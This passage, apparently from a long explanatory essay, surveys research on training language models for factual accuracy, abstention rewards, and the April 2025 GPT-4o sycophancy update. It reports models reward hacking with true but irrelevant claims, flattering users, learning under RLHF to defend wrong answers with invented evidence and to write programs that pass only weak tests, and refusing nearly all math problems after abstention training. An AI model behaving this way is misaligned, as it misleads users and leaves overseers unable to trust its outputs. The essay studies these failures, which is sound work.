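These weaknesses matter more when the checker's score becomes the training reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tried this at Meta with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The checker was a faster version of VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results. The faster version took under five seconds per answer, down from about two minutes.

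They soon ran into reward hacking. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model gave an answer that was nearly all true but contained very little about him. It described him as an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

To counter this, the researchers built a reward with three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

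F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first part is roughly precision. The second part rewards detail. In the third, B is 1 if a model judge rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

On precision alone, an answer with 10 claims, all correct, scores 10/11 ≈ 0.91. An answer with 40 claims, 30 of them correct, scores only 30/41 ≈ 0.73, despite having three times as many correct claims. With λ at 0.1, the highest value the researchers report, the scores become 1.15 and 1.08, so the short answer still scores higher, but by less.

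Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the model with different combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as a model judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's:

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
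| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision wrote the answers the judge rated lowest. Rewarding detail had stopped it from giving too little information, but it now added true generalities that had little to do with the question. The relevance term largely fixed this, although precision fell from 74.5% to 67% or 68%, and the researchers chose the version without the detail term as their main model. The 23-point gain is large, but the training reward and the final test were both based on VeriScore, and no person checked the results because the researchers considered human checking too expensive.

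Other projects have also added counter-terms. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward model's score for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) runs a checker on each sentence of the model's reasoning and adds a reward for a correct final answer, which limits the method to questions with known answers.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave up partial credit. An answer scores 1 if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so extra correct claims can't make up for an error. They trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the lost claims were wrong. The model's score on a general test of answer quality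 barely changed (54.7 before, 53.9 after). The same model trained on VeriScore dropped to 42.2 and tended to write vague, trivially true statements.

An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers even more, though. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and an answer with 30 claims only 21%. The usual penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour keeps the model from shortening its answers too much. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened that penalty, the model produced short, uninformative answers. The reward also lets through false claims that none of the retrieved documents mention, because nothing in those documents contradicts them.

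### Do the gains survive a rerun?

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reran five ways of training for factual accuracy, including Meta's, and compared them on the same Llama model and tests. With two small exceptions, none did significantly better than the model without this training. One exception was a modest gain for Meta's method after the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims. The other was a model whose biographies had shrunk to about three words.

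This is weaker evidence against Meta's result than it sounds, because Amatya and colleagues gave the method only about a tenth of its original training and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The full version may well do better. Their analysis of the reward is more damaging. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from their rerun, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. The relevance term supplied only about a tenth of the average reward. Irrelevant claims were about as common under the other methods that produced long answers, so Meta's reward may not have caused them, but it did nothing to discourage them.

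An accuracy score can mislead when it leaves out refusals. A published model called KnowRL was given some credit in training for declining to answer. On 500 short factual questions, its refusals rose from 10% to 93% and its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the score counted only the questions it answered.

Amatya and colleagues also audited VeriScore. Two of them labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78%, a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted, but 35% of the claims it had rejected should have been accepted. A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds nothing to support it, so training on these scores would reward a model for choosing facts that are easy to find online, whether or not the user needs them.

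## Teaching a model when to answer and when to say it does not know

Even perfect fact-checking would not be enough to teach a model when to answer, because what the model learns from a true label depends on which facts it already knew, and labellers usually cannot find that out.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the development of ChatGPT, made this argument in a talk on 19 April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, he distinguished two kinds of hallucination (a confident false statement): a model may guess wrong, or it may fail to express its uncertainty or question a false premise. He pictured the model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of connected facts. In this picture, fine-tuning adds little to the web and mostly teaches the model how to answer from it.

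When a model is trained on a true answer it doesn't know, it learns to supply a name or date of the right kind even when it doesn't know the correct one. It learns to withhold answers if it is trained to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. Models know different things, so no fixed set of answers suits them all. Schulman therefore favoured reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers.

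### What happens when a model learns new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested part of this argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They used questions built from a database of facts, such as "Where is Benedict located?" (Hubbard County). To find out which facts the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers, each time recording the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. That made 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, as was the case for 36% of the questions. For Benedict, the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

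They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so they did little harm if training stopped when performance peaked, after five to ten passes through the data. After 50 passes, the model had memorised them all. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at its peak and 25.8% at the end of training. Over the same period, its accuracy on questions that the original model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

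A simple formula accounted for most of the variation in accuracy, in percent:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model had learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it.

In the same study, when half the training questions were unknown to the model, replacing their answers with "I don't know" raised accuracy on the questions it chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of all questions, so correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of the total and wrong answers from 57% to 22%.

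The study covered only one model, but other models have shown the same damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three small open models. In their main run, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed near 96% when they left out the unknown facts.

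Gekhman and colleagues had thought the model was probably learning a habit of answering without grounds, but Kaplan and colleagues offer a different explanation. To test the habit explanation, they invented places and taught a model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model could not have known any of these facts, so a habit of groundless answering should have developed equally in both cases. But training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on codes never lowered it by more than 4. The new names seem to have interfered with similar ones already stored. A model that learned that Bergadena is in Greece started making mistakes about Milan. When the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier answers, the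 15-point loss shrank to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

This corrects the interpretation of the 2024 experiment more than it refutes Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues measured damage to facts the model had already learned, but Schulman's argument also covers whether a model bluffs or declines when asked a question it never could answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment on the latter, in which fine-tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions were much like the responses to unfamiliar examples in their training data.

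### What a wrong answer should cost

Whether "I don't know" labels improved PaLM 2-S depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models treat the two as equally bad.

Part of their paper concerns the first stage of training, on existing text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, their theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say it does not know, but the usual right-or-wrong grading discourages this. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave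 no credit for abstaining. A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same in all four benchmarks it examined.

Their remedy is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty L for an error. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set the penalty at:

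L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives it as 2. A model that is 80% sure gains by answering, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 70% it loses, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and at exactly 75% it breaks even. The 10% guess now loses 2.6 points on average. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9.

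Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. They tested this in a revised version of their paper for the journal *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, the models abstained more often, but still not often enough. All four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

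### Objections to the argument

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, argues that models cannot eliminate hallucinations just by becoming more accurate. Some questions, such as the date of an unlisted birthday, have no available answer, however capable the model is.

Stated penalties are also artificial. Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. A model might learn to be careful when it sees a penalty and keep guessing otherwise. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that changing how benchmarks score answers directly changes the training signal only where a developer trains on the benchmark.

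Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea of training a model to abstain. In their view, a language model continues patterns of text and has no internal record of what it does and doesn't know, so rewarding it for abstaining only teaches it another pattern. They argue that only an outside system that checks claims against a trusted database can stop hallucinations. OpenAI maintains in its summary that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain, but this assumes that a model can tell when it is uncertain, which Ackermann and Emanuilov deny.

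The SimpleQA experiment offers better evidence. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, and its wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. The check removed a seventh of the right answers and two-thirds of the wrong ones, so agreement between answers is a usable signal of truth. It is imperfect because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes the check. Right-or-wrong grading would also have given the model a lower score after this change, because accuracy fell by 10 points.

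### Training with three scores

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of scoring as a training reward, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being correct is above 50%.

The method samples several answers to each question and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". A right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from them. A three-score reward rates the abstention higher than the wrong answer, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. An abstention scores above average exactly when the group has more wrong answers than right ones. Nobody has to label the question as known or unknown, because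 the model's own right and wrong answers provide that information as training goes on.

Wei and colleagues trained two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B, which received retrieved documents with each question:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
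| Fine-tuning, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, three scores | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-score reward lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1. The drop in correct answers can be larger when the model has no documents to consult. Averaged over four question sets, the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, went from 22.7% correct before training to 18.6% after, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. Language models graded the answers, and three different judge models gave similar results.

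A worse side effect of the fixed "I don't know" labels was that the withholding Schulman warned about spread to school mathematics, which was not part of the training. Wei and colleagues found that the Llama model solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems before training. After fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The model trained with three scores solved 84.6%.

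### Estimating what a model knows

To make those fixed labels, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and marked it as unknown if none was correct. Sampling makes the label specific to the model, but luck can spoil it. If a model guessed birthdays evenly across the year, 256 guesses would include the right date about half the time:

1 − (364/365)^256 ≈ 0.50

A lucky guess would then make the question count as known, and training would reward the model for guessing. The problem is worse for questions with only a few possible answers. Requiring the model to be right in, say, half of its samples would exclude most lucky guesses, but also facts that it recalls only now and then, which can be valuable training examples. Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on facts it knew unreliably, rather than on facts it always got right.

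These labels also go out of date as the model changes. When Wei and colleagues added their labels to the three-score reward, the results got slightly worse, probably because the labels described the model as it was before training. *REIN* (2026) therefore samples the current model during training and counts a question as known if at least one answer is correct. The paper acknowledges that this test depends on the number of samples and how they are drawn, and that it does not show whether the model has stored the fact.

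### Choosing the threshold and avoiding collapse

The reward for abstaining affects how cautious the model becomes. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.5, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 75% confident. Wei and colleagues tried this with Llama on CRAG. Abstentions rose from 24.0% to 33.7%, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, and correct answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. They concluded that an abstention reward of 0 was best, but they had judged the results with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the more cautious model would score higher, with 3.1 points per hundred questions against −1.6.

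*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut errors considerably without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues that lets users set the threshold for answering. The user states a risk level t between 0 and 1, and the model earns 2t − 1 for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile only when its confidence exceeds t, as in Kalai's scheme.

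A sensible threshold does not guarantee that training will reach it. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed three-way rewards can cause "abstention collapse". The model learned about abstaining mainly from groups of responses that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always gets the higher reward. Once a model declines every time, all its responses get the same score, so nothing in the reward pushes it back towards answering. KARL first trains the model with a right-or-wrong reward, so that it learns what it can answer, and only then rewards abstaining, according to the estimated limits of the model's knowledge.

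*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses the same danger mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. In its remedy, the model states its confidence, and the reward depends on both that confidence and whether the answer is correct, much as forecasts are scored. TruthRL did not collapse, so the danger isn't universal. It is probably greatest when the starting model is seldom right, because more of the groups then contain no correct answer.

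### How often current models answer wrongly

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a set of difficult factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which means a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. At the launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

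Scores have since risen a lot. The table shows the most accurate model at three points in 2026. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score, and the last column includes partial answers.

| Date | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

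The December figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new set, so the last row probably understates the improvement.

Most of the gain came from greater knowledge. The share of questions on which the leading model abstained or gave a partial answer hardly changed, and when Fable 5.2 did not have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time (12 out of 21). In the same situation, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time. But versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, so Argon can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

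A model can also achieve a low rate of wrong answers by declining nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. The ranking at the top also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty were 9 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's answers would score about −29, lower than a model that never answered. Fable 5.2 might abstain more often, though, if the question stated the penalty.

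## Asking people which answer they prefer: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Rewards for abstaining work only where a developer knows which answers are right. People also ask chatbots for advice about a quarrel or an opinion of their poem. These requests have no answer key, so developers ask people which answer they prefer. Users of a popular product also rate answers for free with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings in a new way to train GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It withdrew the new version within days because the model had started to flatter users.

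### Launch and withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of the updated GPT-4o's sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed three days later with more detail. As well as complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

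OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, and neither account gives the weights of the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed to the problem.

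Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's offline test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their worry was about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

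The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings would likely do well on it.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

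### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose labellers compare a confident wrong answer with a hedged right one, and 60% prefer the wrong one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that split into a difference in scores:

score of wrong answer − score of right answer = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

This is an accurate summary of opinion, since it implies that four labellers in ten prefer the right answer. But reinforcement learning pushes the model towards higher scores rather than towards reproducing that split, and the wrong answer always has the higher score.

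Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far the push goes. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model built from people's preferences.) If training reaches its ideal end point, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, then in this example:

new odds of the wrong answer = old odds × e^(β × gap) = old odds × 1.5^β

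Here β is the weight training gives to the score relative to the penalty. If a model starts out giving the wrong answer 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, training raises that share to 27% with β at 1, 65% with β at 5, and 94% with β at 10. If the model never gives the wrong answer before training, the share stays at zero.

A thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two, and OpenAI hasn't explained how it converted the votes into a reward, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The same arithmetic shows how a new signal could make the wrong answer score higher. If the main reward puts the right answer ahead by 0.5 and the thumbs put the wrong one ahead by 0.41, the right answer still leads by 0.09. But if the new signals halve the weight of the main reward, its lead of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25, and the wrong answer leads by 0.16.

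The strength of labellers' preferences matters as well as their direction. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak training, the average log-odds of labellers favouring the flattering answer determines whether training increases or reduces flattery. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 55% of labellers favour the flattering answer, and in the tenth only 5% do. The nine have log-odds of about +0.20 each and the tenth about −2.94, so the average is about −0.11 and training reduces flattery, even though most labellers favoured it in nine of the ten comparisons.

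Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each one, they generated and scored 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made flattery more common on the questions where the reward model scored endorsements higher, and rarer on the rest.

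### What labellers miss and what they reward

One reason people prefer wrong answers is that they don't notice the errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Paid labellers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found one, leaving out refusals:

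| Style of answer | Paid labellers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The labellers ranked the three styles in the reverse of the correct order. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the true error rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two groups on assertive answers is too large to be due to chance. The cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes. When other labellers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, their ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68).

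Labellers can also notice an error and prefer the answer anyway, or share the user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether labellers in Anthropic's published preference data favoured answers that agreed with the user. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict the labeller's choice from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

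The researchers then built a harder test from 266 common misconceptions. After a user stated each misconception, they compared a persuasive reply that agreed with replies that corrected it. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. Human labellers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The labellers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, but they had no internet access to check them.

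Some kinds of flattery increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two of the three kinds Sharma and colleagues measured decreased when they used the reward model to pick the best of several answers from another model. Some flattery was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference data can't be its only source.

### The experiment on misled labellers

Training on approval might also make a model's errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained small models with three stand-ins for human approval:

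- a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers
- a reward model trained on labellers' verdicts about answers and arguments like those in the story task
- for programs, the two easiest unit tests, because labellers in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, this is how often they accepted the wrong answer:

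| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. They learned to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments and invented evidence, and to write tangled programs that passed the labellers' tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed the labeller's own tests.

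Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with its set-up. The training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the stories. Under these conditions, a model can only guess and try to sound convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human labellers or retest the other two versions. The programming task had milder faults, and they doubted that these explained most of its result.

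Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They note that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the stories from one reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long document. The experiment is still good evidence of what happens when nobody scoring the answers can check the source. It is strange to train a model this way to answer questions about a story, but a labeller who judges factual claims without looking anything up is in much the same position.

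### Newer evidence

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, and the early studies of preference data didn't separate the two. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did so for three datasets of human preferences. A model judge rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In validation tests it matched human labels on about 92% of examples. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

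| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two, close to the 60% in the example above. Much of that agreement was deserved. But a reward model doesn't necessarily learn why an answer won, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that many labels correctly favouring agreement with users who are right could train it to reward agreement in general.

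Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who judge replies to their own messages favour agreement more than independent labellers do, because they share the misconceptions in those messages. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, since its voters judge replies to their own messages. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down do the same. But the datasets differ in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't confirm the conjecture.

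Flattery also seems to help companies keep users. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered imagined conflicts and read either a flattering or a less flattering reply from an AI. Flattery raised their rating of the reply's quality by 0.63 points and their intention to use the AI again by 0.82 points. It also made them 2.08 points more certain that they were in the right and 1.34 points less inclined to repair the relationship. After the April incident, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Whether that helps depends on how it measures satisfaction, since counting return visits could also reward flattery.

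Training a model to sound pleasant can also make it less accurate, even when the training uses no preference votes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that after researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer, wrong answers became 7.6 percentage points more common on ordinary questions and 11.0 points more common when the user stated a belief.

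Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on messages written to tempt them into agreeing when they shouldn't. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models among the lowest. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7.0 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older model. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made flattery worse. The low scores show that a model can be useful and still seldom flatter, but they don't show which part of its training is responsible.

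### Why developers still use preference data

Preference data is cheap. Hosking and colleagues paid labellers 30 pence to rate the quality of two answers, while checking a single answer claim by claim cost about $85 in JSFactCheckBench. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users cost nothing to collect, and OpenAI still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

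Votes also capture qualities that labellers can recognise but nobody can fully define, such as the right amount of detail or a tactful tone in a reply to a grieving person. Training on preferences made InstructGPT much more useful. Preference data also carries some information about truth. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured the correction on most questions, and in Hosking and colleagues' data, factual errors lowered an answer's quality rating, though much less than refusals did.

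### Attempts at repair

The simplest fix is to ask about accuracy separately, so that a pleasant style can't make up for a false claim. Hosking and colleagues asked labellers to do this and told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the labellers still missed most errors in assertive answers. They may have missed them partly because they worked quickly. They earned 60 pence for checking two answers for errors, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. They also had trouble separating accuracy from their general impression. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different question, they rated it as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

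More careful labellers do better. The researchers in that study found about eleven times as many errors in the assertive answers as the paid labellers did. OpenAI's expert testers also sensed a problem that its user trial had missed, although they didn't identify it as flattery. OpenAI launched the model anyway, but has since added tests for flattery and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics are good. But expertise and bonuses weren't enough for the teachers, editors and engineering students in Wen and colleagues' study, who had only minutes to check each answer.

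There is little evidence that the obvious remedy, giving labellers more time to check answers, would help. One of the reward models used by Wen and colleagues was trained on labels from people who had no time limit. Training against it misled people about as much as training against Chatbot Arena votes, but this was hardly a fair test, because the reward model wasn't given the stories. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the full story available to both the model and the reward model, the same kind of training made answers more accurate, which suggests that careful labels need to be paired with evidence. A model can also help labellers find errors.

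Another approach replaces labellers with a model, which chooses between pairs of answers using principles written by the developer, such as preferring the more truthful answer. Its choices become preference data, which is used to train a reward model in the usual way. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 as Constitutional AI. According to Sharma and colleagues, Claude 2's reward model learned helpfulness from people and harmlessness from a model's judgements. Written principles are inexpensive to apply and the same for every example, and anyone can read them and object.

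Even a short written instruction can help. Sharma and colleagues put a user's request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement, before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. This reduced the reward model's bias towards flattery without any new labels. On the misconceptions, however, a hypothetical scorer that always preferred the truth still did much better.

A badly worded principle has the opposite effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to turn 20 attractive-sounding values into grading instructions. Under the instructions for "social harmony", the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and another on instructions that favoured the opposite value. In all 20 pairs, the model trained on the attractive value agreed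 inappropriately more often, at an average rate of 39.9% against 36.9%. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Principles also have no effect unless somebody applies them, and although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery in April 2025, none of the launch tests measured it.

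Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty when an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the 60% example, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the wrong answer's lead. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing flattery while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. The method would need a detector that recognises implied agreement and keeps working even when the model is trained to evade it. Because the penalty applies only when the user is wrong, someone must also first fact-check what the user believes.

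## Helping labellers with critiques and debate

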